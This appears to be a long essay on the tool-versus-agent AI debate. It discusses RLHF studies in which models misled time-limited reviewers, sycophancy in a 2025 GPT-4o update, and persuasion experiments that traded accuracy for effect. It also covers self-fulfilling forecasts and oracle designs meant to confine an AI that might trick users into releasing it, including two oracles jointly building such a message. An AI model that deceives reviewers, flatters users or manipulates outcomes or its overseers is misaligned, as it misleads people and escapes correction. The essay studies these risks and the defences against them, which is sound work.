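A commenter on *Tools versus agents* answered that a tool doesn't select its output to maximise anything. It only has to report correctly which plans have the highest values of P, the quantity the user asked about. Another commenter replied that this depends on what P measures. If P accounts for how people will respond to seeing a plan, the plan's score includes the consequences of showing it. They discussed the example of a sturdy bridge, which is easier to follow with numbers.

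Suppose a town council asks a program for the bridge design that will last longest. Design A would last 100 years but destroy a popular park. Design B would last 60 years and leave the park alone. If a design's score is the number of years the bridge would stand if built, A wins by 100 to 60. The tool's defenders are right about this case, because neither the council's opinion of the park nor the wording of the report affects the score, so leaving the park out of the report wouldn't raise it.

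The council may not be happy with such a program. Members might spend a year discussing design A and then vote it down, which was predictable from the start. The builder therefore makes a sensible improvement and changes the score to the expected years of use, which includes the chance of approval. Design A has a 30 percent chance and scores 0.3 × 100 = 30. Design B has a 90 percent chance and scores 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the program now recommends B. The program predicts what the council will do, but it still doesn't choose what to tell the council.

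Now suppose the builder also lets the program write its own report, to make the report clearer. A report on design A that doesn't mention the park has an 80 percent chance of approval and scores 0.8 × 100 = 80, more than either honest report. Nobody told the program to deceive the council, and each of the builder's changes was reasonable.

The reply to Armstrong therefore fails when the score depends on what people do after reading the report and the search also covers what the report contains. Removing either condition prevents this kind of deception. Karnofsky's program removes the second by using a fixed display routine. Such a routine works well for maps, whose form people have settled over centuries, but it may work badly for a new kind of molecule that needs an explanation suited to the reader.

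Even if a fixed routine displays the plans, a program that predicts approval will favour plans that look good in that display. If the display shows cost and lifespan but not parks, design A will look better to the council than it should. This problem is milder because the council can add parks to the display and run the program again.

Another reader thought Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine. Many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form that people could read, so a user could inspect the reasoning without relying on the summary. Less powerful AIs could also help monitor more powerful ones. Somebody objected that most machine-learning methods were already harder to read. The objection has become stronger since 2012, because language models don't store their knowledge in readable statements. They can write out their reasoning in English, but this is another report, which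 may leave out things that affected the answer.

### What human approval filters out

Yudkowsky left open what exactly people gain when a human must approve a plan, and simple arithmetic gives part of the answer.

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 plans and 1 percent of them are good. Careful reviewers examine every plan, approving 90 percent of the good ones and only 2 percent of the bad ones. They therefore approve 90 of the 100 good plans and 198 of the 9,900 bad plans, so 69 percent of the 288 approved plans are bad.

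The review still helps a lot. Without it, people would carry out 9,900 bad plans instead of 198, and 99 percent of the plans they carried out would be bad. But even though the reviewers catch 98 percent of the bad plans they see, an approved plan picked at random is more likely than not to be bad.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 1 percent of the plans are good. If half of them were good, the reviewers would approve 4,500 good plans and 100 bad ones, so about 2 percent of the approved plans would be bad. Karnofsky imagined a program that understands requests about as well as a person does, so he would presumably choose a share closer to half. Yudkowsky expected a scoring rule to leave out much of what people value, in which case most high-scoring plans could be bad.

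It also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are random. If they are, a second team with the same error rates would pass 81 of the 90 good plans and about 4 of the 198 bad ones, and only 5 percent of the final list would be bad. But if the first team approved those 198 plans because the reports were convincing, the same reports may well convince the second team.

The 2 percent figure assumes that nothing has selected the bad plans for their ability to get past a reviewer. If more persuasive reports raised the figure to 10 percent, the reviewers would approve 990 bad plans along with the 90 good ones, and 92 percent of the approved plans would be bad. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems produce reports like that and how well real reviewers cope with them.

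### Reviewers with three minutes

The most direct test concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This resembles the approval rule in the table above. Developers want correct answers, but the ratings measure only how good the answers seem to the raters.

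*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to decide within three minutes which answer was correct. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

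After the models were trained, reviewers approved their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, although the answers were hardly any more correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent, and their overall error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. On the programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the reviewers' simple tests.

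Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence there for the original claims. They described their counter-evidence as only partial, but thought the bugs were enough to put the conclusions in doubt. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they said they weren't questioning the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

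The increase after training is therefore weak evidence about how companies' models behave. But the criticism of the training setup doesn't obviously affect the figures from before the training. Reviewers with a financial reason to be right accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers from a model that had only learned to imitate human arguments, far above the 2 percent in the arithmetic. They had three minutes, and the passages would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. A council deciding on a bridge would take longer, but people often spend less than three minutes on an AI system's answer, partly because they asked the system to save the time that checking would take.

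Some reviewers check an answer by questioning the system. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a weakness in this approach. People usually ask for a second look when something is wrong, so a model may treat a challenge as evidence against its first answer and give up a correct one. A doctor who asks "Are you sure?" and sees the system change its answer has learned little about which answer to believe. The paper suggests training models to keep an answer when they have good grounds for confidence, and designing challenges that make clear whether the person is correcting an error or stating a preference.

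### Training on approval

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them "sycophancy". The approval rule would favour this kind of behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its widely used chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial, among them a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

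The update also passed through a filter like the one in the arithmetic. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against the positive results. It decided to release the update, finished doing so on 25 April, and began to withdraw it three days later.

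The trial with users couldn't have been much protection. When a model's fault is that it pleases people too much, asking them whether they are pleased makes the fault look like an improvement. The testers who noticed it were judging the model by a different standard. But OpenAI discovered the problem within days of release and could reverse it, which supports Karnofsky's belief that people can correct a tool through experience. That correction would have come too late if the advice had already led to something irreversible.

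Sycophancy was not limited to one bad update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on several kinds of personal question. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided against the writer in every case. In 51 percent of cases, on average, the models said the writer was not at fault.

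The researchers then studied what such answers do to people, in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version and others used one that was less ready to take their side. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

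Participants stated these intentions after a short conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The study also compared two chatbots with each other, so it doesn't show how either compares with talking to nobody. Still, the result is relevant to Armstrong's claim that a tool's plans would keep users coming back. He expected this from a superintelligence that had worked out that its own help was useful. Cheng and colleagues found a simpler reason for users to return, which is that they like what the system tells them. Developers have little commercial reason to change it.

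Theoretical work is also making it clearer why training should strengthen this tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formal conditions under which the preferences people express in their ratings skew the reward, and the skewed reward shifts the model's behaviour.

Unlike the bridge program, a language model usually produces the answer and the explanation as a single piece of text, and training on people's ratings affects both. The model needn't predict its reader's reactions while it writes, because the training has already favoured text that gets good reactions. Its reports may therefore lean towards what readers want to hear, even though a defender of tools can correctly say that the model isn't planning to manipulate anyone.

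### Choosing words for their effect

Some experiments have also tested the outcome rule by building systems that choose their words to change what a person thinks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

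One part of this study closely resembles Yudkowsky's search over explanations. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved opinion by an extra 2.3 percentage points. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model. The gain for commercial models was well under one point on average.

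The same method reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other ways of making the models more persuasive also reduced accuracy, some of them by much more. The instruction that made the models most persuasive was to use plenty of facts and evidence. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o received it, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

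The study suggests that the number of claims a model made affected how persuasive it was more than whether those claims were false. Models that made a lot of claims also made more mistakes, but when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. If so, a fact-checker who removed every error from a report would make it more accurate without making it much less persuasive. A council could read 20 true statements in favour of design A and still not learn about the park.

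*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison between AI and human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations, compared with five in Yudkowsky's role-plays as a boxed AI. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

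In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. This is reassuring about lasting changes in belief, but less so about approving a plan, because a council votes once and a change of mind only has to last until then.

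Readers were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned a lot just as often as accurate ones did. A general impression of honesty would therefore be of little help to reviewers, who would have to check individual claims.

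The models in both sets of experiments were told to persuade, and a well-meaning builder wouldn't tell a tool to do that. The experiments measure what can happen when a system chooses its words for their effect on the reader, but not how often an ordinary assistant does so. The participants were also members of the public talking about politics or charity, whereas an engineer reading a report about a bridge knows more about the subject and has more reason to be suspicious.

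One result suggests that builders could limit the length and speed of a tool's reports as a precaution. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in each conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. The limited system was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, but a reviewer has a much better chance of checking 12 claims than 37. However, everything Karnofsky wanted in a report would be hard to fit into 50 words.

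## Answers that change what they predict

A forecast can change what people do, and their actions can determine whether it comes true. This can happen even when the forecast is a single number, with no explanation or wording that might persuade anyone.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run this month, meaning that too many customers withdraw their money at once for the bank to pay them all. If the published estimate is below 50 percent, nearly all customers leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 5 percent. If the estimate is 50 percent or higher, customers rush to withdraw, and the chance is 99 percent. The system only provides the estimate, and its developers reward it only for accuracy.

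They measure accuracy by squared error. A run counts as 1 and no run as 0, and the error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 5 percent has an error of 0.9025 if there is a run and 0.0025 if there isn't, so its expected error is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475. The same calculation for other forecasts gives:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
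|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.0100 |

The forecasts of 5 and 99 percent are both correct, in the sense that each states the true chance of a run once people have read it. But the 99 percent forecast has about a fifth of the expected error of the other, so a system that picks the forecast with the best expected score will cause the run.

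If the forecast is *q* and the true chance is *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. An honest forecast makes the second term zero, which gives the best possible score if the forecaster can't affect the event. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". But a forecaster who can affect the event can also improve the score by making the event more certain.

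Switching to the logarithmic score, another proper rule, doesn't help. It penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, and the expected penalty is 0.199 for the forecast of 5 percent and 0.056 for the forecast of 99 percent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this score is the basis for training today's large language models.

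Both rules favour a forecast that keeps depositors calm when the bank is very sound, and one that causes a panic when it is slightly shaky. If the chance of a run with no alarm raised were 0.5 percent instead of 5, the low forecast would have an expected squared error of about 0.005 and would score better than the high one.

### Easy questions and a simpler world

According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom worried that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict.

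Suppose an oracle is scored on its average error over a year. It can forecast tomorrow's tides almost perfectly but can hardly do better than guess about a close election. If it gives precise answers about tides and vague ones about elections, its users may end up asking mostly about tides, which lowers its average error. The second worry could arise with an oracle that forecasts a city's electricity use. Its forecasts would be more accurate if the city lost a steelworks whose furnaces start at irregular hours, and a gloomy answer to an investor's question about the steelworks might help to close it.

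Both strategies give up some accuracy now for more later, so they improve the score only if it covers many answers. Developers can try to prevent these strategies by scoring each answer separately. That wouldn't prevent the bank run, because the run improves the score of the same forecast that caused it.

### Stable and optimal predictors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts this problem into a general mathematical form. It calls a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. For example, a lender that considers an applicant risky will charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

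In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the settings θ that give a model the lowest average loss on data from a fixed distribution *D*. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use and write it as *D*(θ). They then distinguish two kinds of model:

- A model θ_S is **performatively stable** if, on the data that arise while people use θ_S, no other model would have a lower expected loss.
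- A model θ_O is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest expected loss when each model θ is tested on the data that its own use would produce, *D*(θ).

One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. It lands heads 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each extra point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because the true chance is then 70 + 25/5 = 75 percent. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error, 0.1833, is about 83.3 percent, although the true chance is then only about 76.7 percent. This forecast is off by almost seven points, but it has a lower expected error because it makes the coin more predictable.

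Developers usually respond to changes in their data by retraining. If they start with a forecast of 70 percent for this coin, they observe heads 74 percent of the time. They raise the forecast to 74 percent, observe 74.8 percent, and continue until the forecast approaches 75 percent. Each round finds the best forecast for the last outcomes as if they were fixed, so retraining leads to the stable forecast rather than the optimal one.

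Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining works. Let ε be the most the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit, β the fastest the slope of the loss can change, and γ the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below one, so retraining converges to a single stable model. For the coin the factor is one fifth, so the gap falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

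Without such a limit, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose everyone drives to a beach if the forecast chance of a full car park is below 50 percent, and stays at home otherwise. Retraining will alternate forever between forecasts of 100 percent and 0 percent, and each will be wrong. One of the paper's counterexamples has the same structure, and the optimal forecast there is 50 percent.

The bank example also breaks the condition, because the chance of a run jumps when the forecast reaches 50 percent. Retraining still settles on a forecast, but which one depends on where it starts. A developer whose first forecast is 20 percent will move to 5 percent and stay there, while one who starts at 60 percent will move to 99. Retraining never compares the two results, so it doesn't favor the run as the score does.

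Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small and the loss satisfies certain conditions. A system with little influence on what it predicts can therefore reduce its loss only slightly by exploiting that influence. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the definition of stability and the use of retraining to reach it to neural networks.

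### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Oesterheld and colleagues studied whether developers could remove the problem by changing the scoring rule. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it. In their bank-run example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the three honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent.

Under squared error, the expected errors of these forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The newspaper would score best by announcing that a run is certain. The formula in the example then gives a true chance of 94.6 percent, and the expected error is only 0.054. The best-scoring forecast therefore makes a run likely and also overstates its chance.

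The paper proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is dishonest, even when only one honest forecast exists and the forecaster's influence is weak. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. In simulations of 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes and a squared-error rule, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. The researchers describe this as a toy setting, so it doesn't show how large a real system's errors would be.

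For yes-or-no questions, developers who know a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But the stakes must then vary enormously. An error near 67 percent might cost a human forecaster millions of dollars, while the same error near 50 percent costs a few cents. An AI system trained with such a rule may learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest of several honest forecasts, so it may favour the one that predicts the run. For questions with three or more outcomes, the paper proves that no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

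Oesterheld and colleagues found retraining more promising, along with prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. Both lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts, without selecting among them for a better score.

Armstrong had raised a version of this problem for plans in *Tools versus agents*. A tool that predicts how people will react to its list of options might keep revising the list until their predicted reaction no longer changes it. He suggested that the only stable list might contain a single option so seductive that people feel compelled to take it. He added that this might not happen, and his argument gives no reason to expect only one stable list. The smooth bank example has three stable forecasts, and none of them needs to be irresistible to be stable.

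### Why a good record isn't enough

The newspaper's readers couldn't detect the problem by checking past forecasts. If the system said 99 percent about a hundred banks, about 99 of them would suffer runs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape the data and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such predictors are valuable. The newspaper's system clearly isn't valuable to the bank's customers, but finding that out would require comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different forecast.

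A good forecaster can also have a bad record if people act on the forecasts. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes a teacher who warns students that they will fail. If the students then study and pass, the teacher gets a reputation for false alarms. Levmore argues that good prophets are hard to identify because it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to defeat or fulfil itself. A system that warned of a bank's weakness in time for a regulator to rescue the bank would likewise be scored as less accurate.

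### Does ordinary training create the incentive?

The score creates this incentive, but a trained system may not respond to it. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a story about this disagreement, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). An intern at a company that sells a general prediction machine points out that several forecasts might each come true if published, and worries about how the machine will choose one. A mathematician replies that training doesn't make the machine choose strategically. After each event, training adjusts the machine towards the forecast it should have given, rather than trying out various forecasts and keeping the ones with the best consequences. The machine's forecasts might therefore settle on a self-fulfilling one, or they might keep cycling without settling.

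An economist in the story gives a reason to worry anyway. If parts of the machine compete to predict well, the machine resembles a prediction market, where a trader who can influence an event can bet on it and then cause it. The largest profits come from events that nobody else expected. Demski didn't mean any one character to be entirely right.

The mathematician's point is sound for a system that learns from a fixed stock of past data, because no forecast can change events that have already happened. It is weaker when the system's forecasts influence the data it learns from next. Suppose a man often does what the system predicts he will do. At first the system bases its predictions on his habits, but the predictions make him a little more regular, and training then strengthens the ones that worked. After a year he may be very predictable, even though the training process was not set up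 to find self-fulfilling forecasts.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested some of this with very simple systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They treat an incentive as present whenever some behaviour would improve performance, but say the training method "reveals" it only if the system would learn that behaviour given enough ability and experience.

In one test, a system has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero next time and therefore easy to predict. A system can improve its later score by making a worse forecast now. Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never did this.

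The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to make the bad forecast. The measure of success hadn't changed, but a system that had made the next round easier for itself scored better when the method compared systems, so the method copied it.

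Their other test shows that a short-sighted objective may not be enough either. The system repeatedly chooses between "defect," which earns half a point more now, and "cooperate," which earns a full point more in the next round. A system that learns only from its immediate reward should defect. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from experience, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, without any population-based training. Because the system usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate in rounds where its previous cooperation had already raised the reward, and it credited the current move with the increase.

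The researchers then simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed both its users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also changed the users faster. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only above 60 percent accuracy. This suggests that a weak system can seem harmless because it isn't yet good enough to benefit from its influence.

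Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each system to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any benefit from its changes would go to another system. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation. It would be hard to do with the world's banks because there is only one global banking system.

Ordinary training on past data therefore doesn't create the incentive, and ordinary training on data the system has influenced usually doesn't teach it to act on the incentive. The danger increases when developers select whole systems by their results. A company that runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the best results is doing something like population-based training by hand. But these experiments used tiny models in artificial worlds, so they don't show how often large systems learn to exploit their influence.

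### What navigation apps do to traffic

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, predicts journey times for drivers, but their choices help determine those times. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that such an app is supposed to change traffic, since people who ask for directions intend to drive. The essay warns that advice that suits each driver individually can make an area's traffic much worse, through an effect called Braess's paradox.

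In a standard example of the paradox, 4,000 drivers cross a town by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Then an app shows everyone a shortcut that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time to drive. When everyone uses it, they all drive on both narrow roads, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver gains by switching back, because either old route would now take 85 minutes. The app's advice is correct for each driver and its forecast of 80 minutes is accurate, but everyone arrives 15 minutes later.

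In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users saved an average of 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Users whom the app sent on a different route from their original one saved 12.5 percent of their time. The simulation used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected larger savings in emissions as congestion returned.

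*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) studied how navigation advice affects whole cities. It combined GPS data on journeys in three cities with real recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, then simulated different shares of drivers following the advice. In the simulations, the recommendations substantially changed which roads drivers used and how much carbon dioxide their vehicles emitted, and they reduced emissions in light traffic.

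In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) use a mathematical model to suggest how route advice could do harm. They consider drivers going from one place to another, some following an app and the rest keeping to fixed preferences. Under some conditions, the roads can carry only part of the traffic, and a queue builds up at the starting point. They link this outcome to the share of drivers who use the app.

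All three results come from simulations or equations, so they depend on assumptions about how drivers behave. They support the claim that a tool's advice can change what it predicts, but they are not evidence that a navigation app chooses routes to make its forecasts come true.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs meant to remove the incentive, however intelligent the system is. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle gets its highest possible reward for escaping its users' control and that at least one message would persuade or trick them into releasing it.

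Their first design is the counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. A user asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as whether the bank will suffer a run this month.
2. The oracle writes its forecast.
3. A random process decides whether to withhold the forecast. In this example it does so 1 percent of the time.
4. If the process withholds the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the end of the month, compares the forecast with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
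5. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does anyone read the forecast.

The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its forecast. If customers who see no forecast behave as they do after a low one, the chance of a run in those cases is 5 percent. If the reward for a withheld forecast is 1 minus the squared error, a forecast of 5 percent has an expected reward of 0.01 × (1 − 0.0475) = 0.009525. A forecast of 99 percent has an expected squared error of 0.9311 when withheld, so its expected reward is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9311) = 0.000689. The oracle therefore forecasts 5 percent. The newspaper usually publishes that figure, and the customers stay calm.

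The same reasoning applies to a message that would free the oracle. By the time users read the message, the oracle has already received its reward of zero and shut down, and a withheld message can't free it.

Withholding one answer in a hundred is a small loss to the newspaper, but the oracle learns only from the withheld answers. If the newspaper asked about one bank a day, the oracle would get three or four scored forecasts a year. Withholding more answers would speed up learning but leave the newspaper with fewer.

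The counterfactual oracle's answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. When people did see it, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publication raised the actual profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only on withheld forecasts. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle isn't trained to find it.

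*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a prediction of a future risk should ideally lead people to prevent what it predicts. A forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the warning gives them the chance to do so.

A prediction can also mislead the people who use it. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low predicted risk because doctors had been treating such patients more aggressively. The prediction was reasonable for patients who continued to get that care, but could become false if a doctor took it as a reason to give them less. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) studies a similar baseline prediction, of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. It finds that this prediction can remain stable under retraining in certain conditions, but doesn't give the lowest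 error once people use the system.

Removing the incentive to cause a bank run doesn't always prevent one, either. Suppose the bank is in serious trouble and the chance of a run is 60 percent even if nobody publishes a forecast. When the newspaper prints the counterfactual oracle's accurate forecast of 60 percent, the chance rises to 99 percent. The oracle gains nothing from the increase, but the customers are no better off than if it did.

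The design also depends on what people do after the process withholds an answer. If the newspaper asked a second oracle, the first would have to predict what would happen when people read the second one's forecast. If it predicted that the second would say 99 percent, its own most accurate forecast would also be about 99 percent, and it would give that answer on the days when people read it too. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that nobody ask the question again. Customers might also take the unusual lack of a forecast as a bad sign, and withholding it would then affect the bank too.

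The design can handle only a fairly limited range of questions. If a doctor asks whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment on the occasions when nobody reads the answer, or the automatic system will have no result to compare the answer with. A request to invent a cure is harder still, because a machine would have to synthesise and test a molecule without any person learning what it was. The patients in the trial would then be exposed to the oracle's choice before anyone had reviewed it.

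*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that withholds answers only inside the system's planning calculation. The system works out the best answer as if nobody would read it, but people can read every answer, so none are lost. The accuracy of the answers depends on how well the system models a world without its forecasts, and this variant removes the test of that model that occasionally withholding real answers would provide.

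### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The users write a list of allowed answers, and the oracle picks one. In the simplest version the list is "yes" and "no". A more generous version would allow any message shorter than the shortest dangerous one, although nobody knows how to estimate that length reliably.

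Suppose an investor wants to know which of five companies' shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names one, and the investor may act on the answer. A week later, the oracle gets a reward based on the company's rank: 1 for first place, 0.75 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Because the oracle can only name a company, it can't add a persuasive argument or hide instructions in a long report. Its reward must depend only on this one answer, because otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that together form a harmful message.

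This design prevents the oracle from sending a dangerous message, but it doesn't prevent a self-fulfilling one. Suppose the newspaper asks "Will there be a run on the bank?" and prints the answer. If "no" will be right 95 percent of the time and "yes" 99 percent, an oracle that gets one point for being right will say "yes", and that one word is enough to cause the run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. This advice is sensible but difficult to follow, because users must know in advance how people will react to each possible answer. That seems manageable for a question about the weather but much harder for one about share prices.

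One advantage of the design over the counterfactual oracle is that people can judge the results themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a funder gives the oracle a list of research projects and asks which is most likely to succeed. The funder pays for the oracle's pick and for another project chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective. A doctor could do something similar with a list of ten existing drugs. But the oracle only picks from the list, so it can't suggest a molecule that nobody has considered.

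A longer list of possible answers would make the oracle more useful but harder to check for danger. A choice among 1,024 answers carries ten bits of information. If the users trust only messages of up to five bits, or 32 possible answers, they might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. That is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a message that persuades the users to release both oracles. The oracles wouldn't need to communicate, because each could work out what the other was likely to say.

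## Whether general ability needs goals

Armstrong and his co-author designed their oracles to confine a system that pursues a reward. Those precautions would be unnecessary if a machine could have general ability without pursuing goals, as Karnofsky expected. One of his reasons was that software kept outdoing people in surprising new areas, and nearly all of it could run as a tool.

Yudkowsky thought that a planning oracle and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both need a model of the world that predicts what an action will lead to, and a way to find the user within that model. In his analogy, a specialist who has optimised sales for an orange company can do the same for a banana company. He conceded that leaving out self-modification would avoid one kind of problem, but he expected most of the work to remain.

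The two positions are more compatible than they sound. If a planner and an agent share nearly all their machinery, then, as Karnofsky claimed, leaving out the step that carries out the plan shouldn't make a system much less able. But anyone who has built the planner is very close to having an agent. Neither side could know in 2012 how developers would produce this machinery, or whether the process would give it goals.

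### Drexler's services

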